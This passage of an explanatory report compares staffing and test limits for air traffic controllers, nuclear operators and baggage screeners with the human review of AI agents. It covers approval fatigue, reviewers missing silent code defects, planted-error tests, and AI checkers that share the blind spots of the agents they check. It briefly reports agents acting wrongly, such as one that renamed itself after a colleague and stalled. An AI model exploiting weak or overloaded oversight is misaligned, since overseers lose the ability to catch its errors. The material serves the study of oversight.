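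The FAA planned to make the cuts in steps but never reached the last two. *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* (2025), from the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), lists the steps.

| Date in November 2025 | Planned cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4% | 4% |
| 11 | 6% | 6% |
| 13 | 8% | 6% |
| 14 | 10% | 6% |
| 15 | 10% | 3% |
| 17 | 10% | None |

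AAAE's *FAA to Terminate Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports* recounts that the FAA issued the order because staff shortages were causing fatigue and raising the risk, and because it doubted the system could keep handling so many flights. The FAA acted without waiting for a crash, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) described the triggers as a "leading indicator", a number that changes before safety does.

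By 12 November the triggers had fallen from a peak of 81 to four, according to the local news site Mahomet Daily. The shutdown ended that day. The FAA froze the cut at 6%, then halved it, and lifted it on 17 November. Its safety staff recommended each change after reviewing the data. Most of the improvement presumably came from controllers returning to work, so the episode provides little evidence of how much risk the cuts themselves removed.

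The FAA's (2025) order required the same percentage cut in flights at each of the 40 airports, whether or not the local facility was short of staff. It covered only scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. If a facility has lost 20% of its controllers and its traffic falls by 6%, the remaining 80% of the staff handle 94% of the flights, so each controller still has about 18% more work than usual. To bring the workload back to normal, the FAA would have had to cut flights there by 20%. Some uniformity makes sense, because a flight from a well-staffed airport may land at a badly staffed one, but a cut much smaller than the shortage leaves tired controllers with too much work.

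Cutting flights was also expensive. Delta Air Lines alone estimated that it lost about $200 million from the shutdown. That figure covers the whole shutdown, not just the ordered cuts, but it helps explain why a regulator would want strong evidence before ordering cuts and why airlines would want them to end quickly.

### Hourly limits at Newark

The FAA had already limited flights at Newark airport, near New York, before the shutdown. In spring 2025 the airport had equipment failures, runway construction and a shortage of the controllers who guide its arriving and departing planes. The FAA capped traffic at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during construction and at 34 of each at other times. It later raised the cap to 36 of each under an order set to run until 24 October 2026.

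An hourly cap protects controllers better than a daily percentage cut. Airlines could meet a 6% daily cut by dropping early-afternoon flights and leaving the evening rush unchanged, but a cap of 36 arrivals an hour would require them to spread flights out. Similarly, a lender whose software is limited to 1,200 reviewable decisions a day could still send them all to its reviewers between 9 and 10 in the morning.

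### What carries over to AI

These industries have advantages that AI deployers lack. A reactor operator does much the same job on the same plant for years, while a company may replace its AI model several times in one year, and each new model makes different mistakes. NuScale could also take its scenarios from a catalogue of accidents that engineers had studied for decades. No such catalogue exists for AI agents, so a deployer would have to build its scenarios from its own past errors and would miss kinds of error it hadn't seen yet.

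Approval was also slow. NuScale submitted its plan 13 months after the trials with crews of three, and the NRC took another 11 months to approve it. An AI deployer on that timetable would already have retired the model by the time the regulator approved its use. Having a regulator review every case therefore seems workable only for a few very dangerous uses. The trials themselves, however, took only six runs with six people, and a hospital or a bank could probably do something similar within weeks.

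The NRC approved three operators for a NuScale plant on the condition that it had certain displays, certain training and a small number of essential human actions. If one of those changes, the evidence no longer shows that three operators are enough. Because AI changes so quickly, a permission for an AI system could usefully include a similar list of the features that the reviewers' test depended on, so that everyone knows when a model update calls for a new test.

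The nuclear rules on recent practice would also transfer easily to AI oversight. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to the text on FindLaw. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. Reviewers of AI output also need recent practice, especially senior staff who review only when the queue gets long.

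Reducing activity when staff are short should be easier with AI than with aircraft. A company can slow its software in minutes without stranding passengers, though people waiting for a benefit payment would still suffer. Finding out about the shortage is harder. The FAA employs the controllers and sees its staffing triggers every day, whereas an AI regulator doesn't see a private company's rota. A company that would have to cut its output also has a good reason not to report that reviewers are off sick.

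Regulators can also respond to a shortage by letting the remaining staff work longer hours. In 2020, when the pandemic threatened to leave nuclear plants without enough healthy staff, the NRC offered them 60-day exemptions from its limits on working hours, as Sonal Patel reported in Power Magazine. Staff could work 12-hour shifts for up to 14 days in a row. The country needed the electricity, so this may well have been the right decision. But a company with a backlog of AI decisions can usually claim that its work is urgent too, and longer shifts will cost it less than slower software. Unless the permission states in advance how far output must fall when reviewers are missing, the remaining reviewers will probably work longer hours.

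## Airport baggage screening: testing reviewers with planted threats

NuScale tested its operators in a simulator, but many airports test baggage screeners during their normal shifts by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Some airports have done this long enough for researchers to check how informative the scores are.

### How Threat Image Projection works

Airports test screeners with Threat Image Projection (TIP). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) describes the usual version, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software reveals whether it planted one. If it did, it records a hit, removes the fake item and has the screener check the bag again. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag. When a screener lets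 a planted threat through, the software reveals it and records a miss.

EU rules, published by EUR-Lex (2023), forbid any sign that a planted image is coming. Each screener logs in under a unique identifier, and the system must store individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, in its own version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015).

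The same regulation limits time at the screen. Screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes in a row and then stop for at least ten minutes, according to the text quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre. This limit is well below the half hour after which Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals. The AI Act sets no similar limit for people who oversee AI systems.

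### What the scores decide

European airports must evaluate each X-ray screener every six months and use the results to plan training. Screeners must also recertify at least every three years, which includes passing an image test. Those who don't recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their right to do the job. Many airports act sooner when a screener's threat image projection (TIP) score falls below the minimum, requiring the screener to retrain and pass an image test before returning to the machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

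Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required any training institute that certifies screeners for the authorities to be independent of the companies that employ them. The requirement does not cover evaluations of screeners' performance at work, so employers can still do those themselves.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) retrains screeners whose monthly TIP score falls below a secret target, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The GAO also found that airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing results limited the TSA's ability to use the data to improve training.

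These rules make one person's permission to review depend on their tested ability to catch errors. A capacity condition would use the whole team's scores to limit how much work the team may receive.

### How well the scores predict real detection

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first checked whether screeners' scores were consistent, since a screener might do well one month by getting easy images. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. For scores that affect someone's job, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

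The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, or about 58 a month. If American screeners see a similar number, a monthly score is at best a rough measure of a screener's detection rate, because someone who catches 88% of threats over the long run would score anywhere from about 80% to 96% in most months by chance.

The researchers then compared TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in the covert tests. An earlier study by other researchers had found this link in one set of data but not in another, so this larger study adds useful support. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than their TIP scores.

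TIP is therefore better at ranking screeners than at measuring how many real threats they catch. A ranking is enough to decide who needs training, but a capacity condition depends on the detection rate, so a regulator would have to treat a planted-error score as probably too high.

One reason may be that some planted images are too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and 34% had an unnatural placement or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected into bags. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before. Average scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to skill and how much to familiarity.

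### Why people miss rare errors

Real bombs almost never appear at airport checkpoints, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The problem also affects breast screening, where about three or four in every 1,000 women have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

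Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, or want more evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

Wolfe's team later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was adding short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done. This remedy also increased false alarms.

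TIP spreads a similar treatment over the whole shift. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach on students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the normal condition, 10% of 250 screens contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 screens that all contained one, raising the overall share to 25%. With the added screens, students found more of the Ts on the original 250, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later version with two possible targets and eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%. Another experiment suggested that the improvement came from seeing targets more often rather than from the feedback alone.

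Planting errors improves the performance it is meant to measure. This helps an airport that never stops planting threats. But a company that planted errors for a week before an inspection and then stopped would report a detection rate its reviewers no longer achieved. An inspector who planted errors in a fifth of all cases would also get an inflated rate. Any reported detection rate should state what share of cases had planted errors, and the company should keep planting them at about that share for as long as it relies on the rate.

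Reviewing planted errors takes time. If the lender with 17 reviewers planted errors at a rate of 3%, it would add 36 reviews to its usual 1,200 a day, or 144 minutes of work. Its reviewers would be busy 99% of the time instead of 96%, which would leave almost no spare time for peaks, so the lender would probably need an 18th reviewer.

### The American covert tests

In 2015, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to get banned items through checkpoints at dozens of American airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* recounts that the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress the testers had no "specialized background or training".

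Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result. If checkpoints caught 12% of such attempts, the chance of catching three or fewer of 70 would be about 2.5%.

In response, the department's secretary summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of the preliminary results, according to testimony by the department's inspector general's office (DHS OIG), and the TSA gave its screeners an eight-hour course. In 2017 the inspector general's covert tests again found deficiencies in screeners' performance. The results are classified, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), so nobody outside government can tell whether the detection rate had improved.

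GAO also found problems with the TSA's own covert tests. It had judged the detection rates from an earlier programme unreliable, and in 2019 it reported that the TSA still couldn't ensure the quality of tests run by airport staff. This is relevant to deciding who should run such tests for AI. TSA inspectors had also submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none.

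### Why TIP and covert tests can disagree

A workforce could have TIP scores near 90% and still do terribly in covert tests, because TIP covers only the reading of X-ray images, while a covert test can also involve metal detectors, body searches and the staff's response to an alarm. ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reports that in one of the 2015 tests, screeners failed to find a fake bomb taped to a tester's back even after the tester set off an alarm. Even a perfect reader of X-ray images couldn't have caught it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but the figure describes whole checkpoints.

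Covert testers also choose their methods, whereas TIP software picks items and positions at random. The 2015 teams were trying to beat the system, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often an average smuggler would succeed. TIP can show which screeners need help, but 70 tests spread over dozens of airports are too few to do that.

AI deployers could see the same disagreement. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors visible in the summary on their screen, but a third of all errors are in documents the summary leaves out. A test that plants errors only in summaries would give a detection rate of 90%, while the true rate would be 60%.

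### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch each planted error with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, they catch all *n* errors with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose the regulator requires a detection rate of at least 90%. A team at exactly 90% would get a perfect score on 28 tests 5.2% of the time (0.9²⁸ = 0.052) and on 29 tests 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). A worse team would do so less often. A perfect score on 29 tests is therefore enough to support a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

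The general formula is *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*p*). For a required rate of 95% it gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 catches out of 59.

If the team misses some, the regulator has to add up the chances of zero misses, one miss and so on up to the number the team missed, and find the number of tests at which the total falls below 5%.

| Misses allowed | Tests needed to support at least 90% | Tests needed to support at least 95% |
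|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

The shortest test, with 29 items, takes the least effort but is unfair to good teams. A single miss fails it, so a team that really catches 98% of errors would pass only 56% of the time. The same team would pass 93% of the time on the 76-item test, which allows three misses. A deployer confident in its reviewers should prefer the longer test.

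The regulator must fix the number of tests and allowed misses in advance and limit retakes. A team that catches exactly 90% of planted threats has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-test version on one attempt, but if it could make ten attempts and report the best result, its chance would be 38%.

These numbers also apply to the team as a whole. If one of the lender's 17 reviewers caught nothing, there would be a 17% chance that none of 29 randomly assigned tests reached that person. Giving each reviewer 29 tests would take 493 planted cases, or about 14 working days at 36 a day. That seems feasible for a large lender, but a deployer with 20 decisions a week would have to rely on separate test sessions.

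Passing the test supports only a minimum catch rate, so a deployer needs more cases to estimate the rate itself. Ninety catches out of 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 82% to 95%, and 360 out of 400 narrow this to about 87% to 93%. Both the minimum and the estimate assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and adding more tests doesn't correct for planted errors that are too easy.

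### False alarms

A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the test also has to measure false alarms, meaning correct outputs that reviewers reject.

Suppose an AI makes 1,200 decisions and 40 are wrong. One reviewer catches 90% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct decisions, so they catch 36 errors and raise 58 false alarms. A second reviewer catches 95% and rejects 25%, so they catch 38 errors and raise 290 false alarms. That is 116 more false alarms for each extra error caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms cause. A false alarm at an airport usually leads to a short bag search, but one on a loan application could lose the applicant a house.

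TIP is weak at measuring false alarms. The system Buser and colleagues studied didn't record them separately, because many of the bags that screeners rejected did break a rule, such as the one on liquids. The researchers suggest planting complete images of bags, some of which contain no threat. An AI deployer could similarly plant outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. A team that accepts all 29 planted correct outputs has shown, with 95% confidence, that it accepts at least 90% of correct outputs.

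### Planting errors in AI outputs

Airports will soon have to adapt TIP to AI themselves. ECAC (2026), a body of European aviation authorities, plans a concept paper on using TIP with software that detects prohibited items automatically. Four things would have to change for other deployers to use TIP, including those that might plant errors in AI agents' approval queues.

The first is the supply of realistic errors. A European airport that wants TIP to replace classroom training needs a library of at least 6,000 images showing 1,500 different threat articles. A lender has no such library and would have to start with its own past mistakes. It should insert them into genuine files, since the least convincing TIP images are those where the threat doesn't fit its surroundings. For example, it could change the income in an AI summary so that the figure no longer matches the applicant's payslip.

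Tests are harder to hide from office reviewers than from baggage screeners. A screener sees a bag for a few seconds, but a loan reviewer can look up an invented applicant and find that no such person exists. This is another reason to alter genuine files instead. Reviewers can know that tests happen, as screeners do, as long as they can't tell which cases are tests. Even airports struggle to keep covert tests secret when there are few testers and staff know them, according to ECAC (2026).

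The planted error must also be harmless if the reviewer misses it. A fake gun exists only on the screen, but a planted wrong account number could send money to a stranger. AESIA keeps forced errors out of live work because of this danger. The software has to block the altered action after the reviewer approves it, and the deployer should test that block before relying on it. After the test, the original output has to go back into the queue because nobody has reviewed it yet.

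The message after each test can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners only meet planted threats, they may assume a bag is safe once they learn it held no planted item. A loan reviewer who flags a real error and learns that it wasn't a test might likewise conclude that it was a false alarm. The system should send every flagged case that wasn't a test for further checks, even if the reviewer no longer suspects an error.

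Errors that nobody has thought of are the hardest problem. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two different letters but planted only one of them, detection of the other didn't improve. If a lender plants only wrong incomes, its reviewers may get very good at catching those but no better at noticing other errors, such as the model starting to treat two applicants with the same name as one person. Outsiders can invent new kinds of error, as covert testers do, but they have blind spots too.

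A deployer can also have experts re-examine a random sample of approved outputs from scratch, which can reveal real errors of any kind. This is slow because errors may be rare. If 1% of approved outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about three errors, and re-examining the sample at 30 minutes per output would take 150 hours.

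## AI agents at work: approval requests that outrun reviewers

Baggage screeners focus on a single task, and European rules limit how long they do it without a break. People who oversee AI agents at work usually check the agents' work while using them for another task, such as building software or collecting information. In an October 2026 study, 36 people overseeing a coding agent this way fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes in its work.

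### How people oversee an agent

Magentic-UI, a tool from Microsoft researchers that lets an agent use a web browser, has most of the common oversight features. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch the browser live and take over at any point. The agent needs permission for actions it can't reverse, such as payments. At the end, the user gets an answer and a record of the steps, with screenshots.

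When the researchers asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to try the tool, eight said they would rather do other work while it ran than watch it live. Only two participants noticed when the agent wrongly assumed that a family buying aquarium tickets lived outside Washington state. The tool prompted one of them, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment.

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out, so a user could approve every plan and still know little about what the agent did. Anthropic also compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the typical task's value rose by about 25% over the seven months.

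Most stretches of unsupervised work were short, at least until early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the median at about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025. After 45 minutes, the user has to review a large amount of work at once, and later work already builds on any early mistakes.

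Permission prompts stop the agent before it does any damage, but users approve so many that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. A log would still show that a person had approved every action.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's staff can't keep up with their agents' output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Checking it would have taken longer, because they would have had to look up any doubtful figures.

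Fortin (2026) reports in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that interactive agent sessions were idle about 80% of the time because a person hadn't answered yet. One engineer compared the work to looking after small children, who make as much noise about an unopened drink as about a cut finger. Someone with ten requests waiting can't tell which is urgent without reading them all.

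An agent waiting for permission is fairly harmless, because it can't take risky actions such as deleting a database. But a manager may see the waiting as waste, and the easiest way to reduce it is to let agents do more without asking. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If keeping them busy doesn't matter, idle time is a poor reason to remove approvals.

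Fortin also reports that engineers were committing code at five times the rate of six months earlier. If each change still took as long to review, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would now need five hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee was also spending 20% more time in meetings than a year before. A staffing calculation based on last year's figure for usable minutes would overstate how much they can review.

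Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work," building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their output. The share of agent sessions used to manage and check other agents rose from 10% to 22%. This could mean that Anthropic's staff are overseeing their agents better, or that they are reading summaries because they no longer have time to read the work itself. The figure doesn't show which is true or how many errors anyone caught.

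Anthropic is an unusual employer because it builds the agents, and its staff are probably better than most at using them. But other companies can buy much the same agents, and few will have engineers to spare for building monitoring tools.

### "Looks Fine to Me": the hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people catch in an agent's code. The 36 participants all knew basic Python programming, and each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

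For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly broken in two. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a timetable function merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with recorded outcomes; one other outcome went unrecorded. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

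In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks, so laziness doesn't explain the misses very well. The researchers traced how far each participant got.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

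Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The most common failure was making an extra check that wasn't relevant. Many people reran the example they were given or asked the agent to "check" its code, and neither was likely to reveal a problem with refunds. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it at once, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants had the revealing result on their screen but misread it.

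Reviewers were highly confident because the code looked plausible and had passed the checks. Their confidence barely varied with the difficulty of the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error and only one of 12 fixed the timetable error, but average confidence was 4.5 and 4.1, respectively. An employer would therefore learn very little from asking reviewers whether they were sure.

People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates the extra time they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% against 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures diligence by counting clicks and keystrokes would have missed this. The researchers also tracked eye movements and heart rate, but neither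 reliably predicted who would find the defect.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI in fixing silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. A company that picks reviewers for their enthusiasm about agents may miss the people best able to fix these defects.

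Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them their first results, though practice may explain part of this. They also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but the reminder seems to wear off almost immediately, which would support planting errors often if the result held in a larger sample.

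The 39% figure isn't an estimate for professional programmers. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and not worth much effort, and people presumably check more carefully when a customer will lose money. On the other hand, the tasks were single functions with a page of requirements, and defects are much harder to find in a large program.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes. Someone who asks an agent to research a question often has only the answer and a record of how the agent reached it, and that record can be long and repetitive.

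In the Magentic-UI trial, the 12 employees each gave the agent three set tasks. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and three people noticed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested different summaries of the record on a group of 12 people, most of whom had been in the first trial. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. In their explanations, participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow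 a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as copying the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements, with links to the matching screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
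| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one.

Saving 41 seconds for each error caught is still worthwhile, because a deployer could review more cases, or the same cases with fewer people. But the new interface also made people more confident in their wrong answers, and a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A deployer that buys better review software should therefore retest its reviewers rather than assume that they now catch more errors.

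### Why similar agents need different amounts of review

Reviewers have less to do if the agent can identify its own doubtful work. This explains the difference, mentioned earlier, between two systems with nearly equal accuracy, one of which needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Scale AI's study *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

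GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 audited patient records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone on 375 development cases, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Each system also stated its confidence in each answer, and the researchers used these cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each system. Answers below the cut-off would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand. The researchers then tested the cut-offs unchanged on 375 new cases. To qualify, the AI and clinician together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence.

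Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was more informative. A randomly chosen right answer of its had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, so no cut-off was useful, and it qualified only by sending every case to a person. Across the 16 systems in the study, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well a system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

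Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a clinician would get 90% of the cases right, but no clinician reviewed them. They also calculated the lowest clinician accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital whose clinicians were right 75% of the time could use Sonnet 5 under this policy but not GPT-5.4. A hospital that adopted the 39.2% figure without testing its clinicians might be running a system that fails the standard.

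Assuming that clinicians score 90% also means that no amount of review can raise the combined score above 90%. Raising the target from 76% to 85% meant that people had to review more than nine in ten cases for every system. A 76% target is low for medicine, so most real uses would require people to review a much larger share of cases than that target does.

Another limitation is that a confident wrong answer never reaches a person, so a deployer using this kind of cut-off would have to check some of the accepted answers too. It would also have to repeat the test when it changes the model, because the researchers treat a qualification as evidence about one version of a system doing one kind of work.

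### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think that "oversight degrades the overseer", so that it gets worse the longer people do it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over routine work, operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when the automation fails.

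Applied to agents, the argument starts with a user who wants the task finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. The more often a shortcut works, the less practice the user gets at proper checking. People who learn a job with agents from the start may never acquire that skill.

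Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on people's responses. If a tired user approves a bad action and the developer treats the approval as a sign of quality, the next model may be more likely to repeat the action.

They want developers to add friction at important moments, so that users have to stop and think, and to design interfaces that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. Employers should train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between duties and give them ways to keep up their professional skills.

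These measures take reviewer time. If extra friction added 30 seconds to each of the lender's 1,200 daily reviews, the lender would need 19 reviewers instead of 17. If reviewers also spent one day in five assessing loans without AI to stay in practice, it would need 23. A company that calculates its staffing without these measures will have too few reviewers to introduce them later.

Approval fatigue and shortcuts are well supported, and the missed refunds in *Looks Fine to Me* fit the argument. The claim that months of using agents destroys people's ability to oversee them is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on evidence from older forms of automation, users' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent agent users did no worse than others, but a single session with 36 people couldn't rule out a slow decline. It would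 be sensible to retest reviewers regularly, which would reveal any decline, and to include some new hires, since they may never have done the work by hand.

### The Gradient Institute's limits on review load

The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, described earlier, has the most detailed advice on what to do when reviewers can't keep up. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set load limits and, when they exceed them, slow their agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

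Suppose a company's agents propose refunds and changes to supplier contracts, and two people review them. Each can review 70 items a day at four minutes an item, so together they can review 140. One morning the agents are on course to produce 200 that day. The company could slow all of them by 30%. If 60 of the items were routine refunds of a few euros, it could instead pause the agent proposing them and leave the rest running. A third reviewer would raise capacity to 210, but only if that person were already trained. Few companies could train someone that quickly, so in practice they have to rely on slowing or pausing agents.

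The warning signs that the report tells organisations to track also appear at different speeds. A growing queue is visible within an hour, but planted errors take much longer to give a clear result. If the company added them at a rate of 2%, its reviewers would see about three a day, and reaching 29 would take two working weeks. If reviewers started approving requests carelessly under pressure, the queue would stay short in the meantime, so the company would see a reassuring sign before it had clear evidence of missed errors. Before the pressure arrives, it therefore has to set the maximum at a load where a test has already shown that its reviewers catch errors.

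Slowing agents works best when one organisation controls all of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from one where several organisations' agents work together under shared rules, and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A shop can slow its own purchasing agent but not the suppliers' agents that send it offers. If incoming messages also create work for reviewers, the shop needs a way to delay or refuse them. Otherwise, another company could push the shop over its limit by running more agents.

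The advice is not legally binding. The Australian government paid for the report but doesn't guarantee its accuracy or commit to following it, and the researchers say they make no policy recommendations. A company that adopts the limits can raise them whenever they become inconvenient.

Even so, the advice is valuable because it covers what happens after a limit is exceeded. Many oversight policies let a person stop a system, but this one ties that decision to a number someone set in advance, under less pressure.

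### AI-assisted review

A company could also have a second AI system check the first one's work and send only the suspicious parts to people. This seems almost unavoidable when agents produce more than anyone can read. The second system doesn't get bored partway through a long record, and it can compare every step with every other.

There is some evidence that having a second system read the whole record would help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 runs in which teams of AI agents failed at a task. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run ended, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The agents typically made the mistake in the first fifth of the run. In a separate example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent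 the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked only at the end would have seen an agent waiting, but a second system reading the whole record could have noticed the wrong name immediately.

The study judged that independent AI reviewers could have reached most of the failures, but it did not test this by running such reviewers. It also covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often reviewers would raise false alarms about successful ones. Claude, an AI system, did the reading and labelling. Its labels were broadly compatible with earlier human ones, but if Claude overlooks some kinds of mistake, the results may omit them.

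The main danger of AI-assisted review is that the reviewing system may make the same mistake as the system it checks. Two systems trained on similar data may misread an ambiguous document in the same way, and two copies of one model are especially likely to. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who asked the agent to check its own code had this problem. The new Magentic-UI interface also had it, in a less obvious way. Its ticks relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. This may partly explain why people were so confident when they missed an error.

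An invented example shows how much shared blind spots matter. A company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewing all of them at four minutes each would take 137 people. The company instead uses an AI checker that flags suspicious outputs, along with 5% of the correct ones, and people review whatever it flags, catching 90% of the errors they see.

| | Checker with different blind spots | Checker with shared blind spots |
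|---|---|---|
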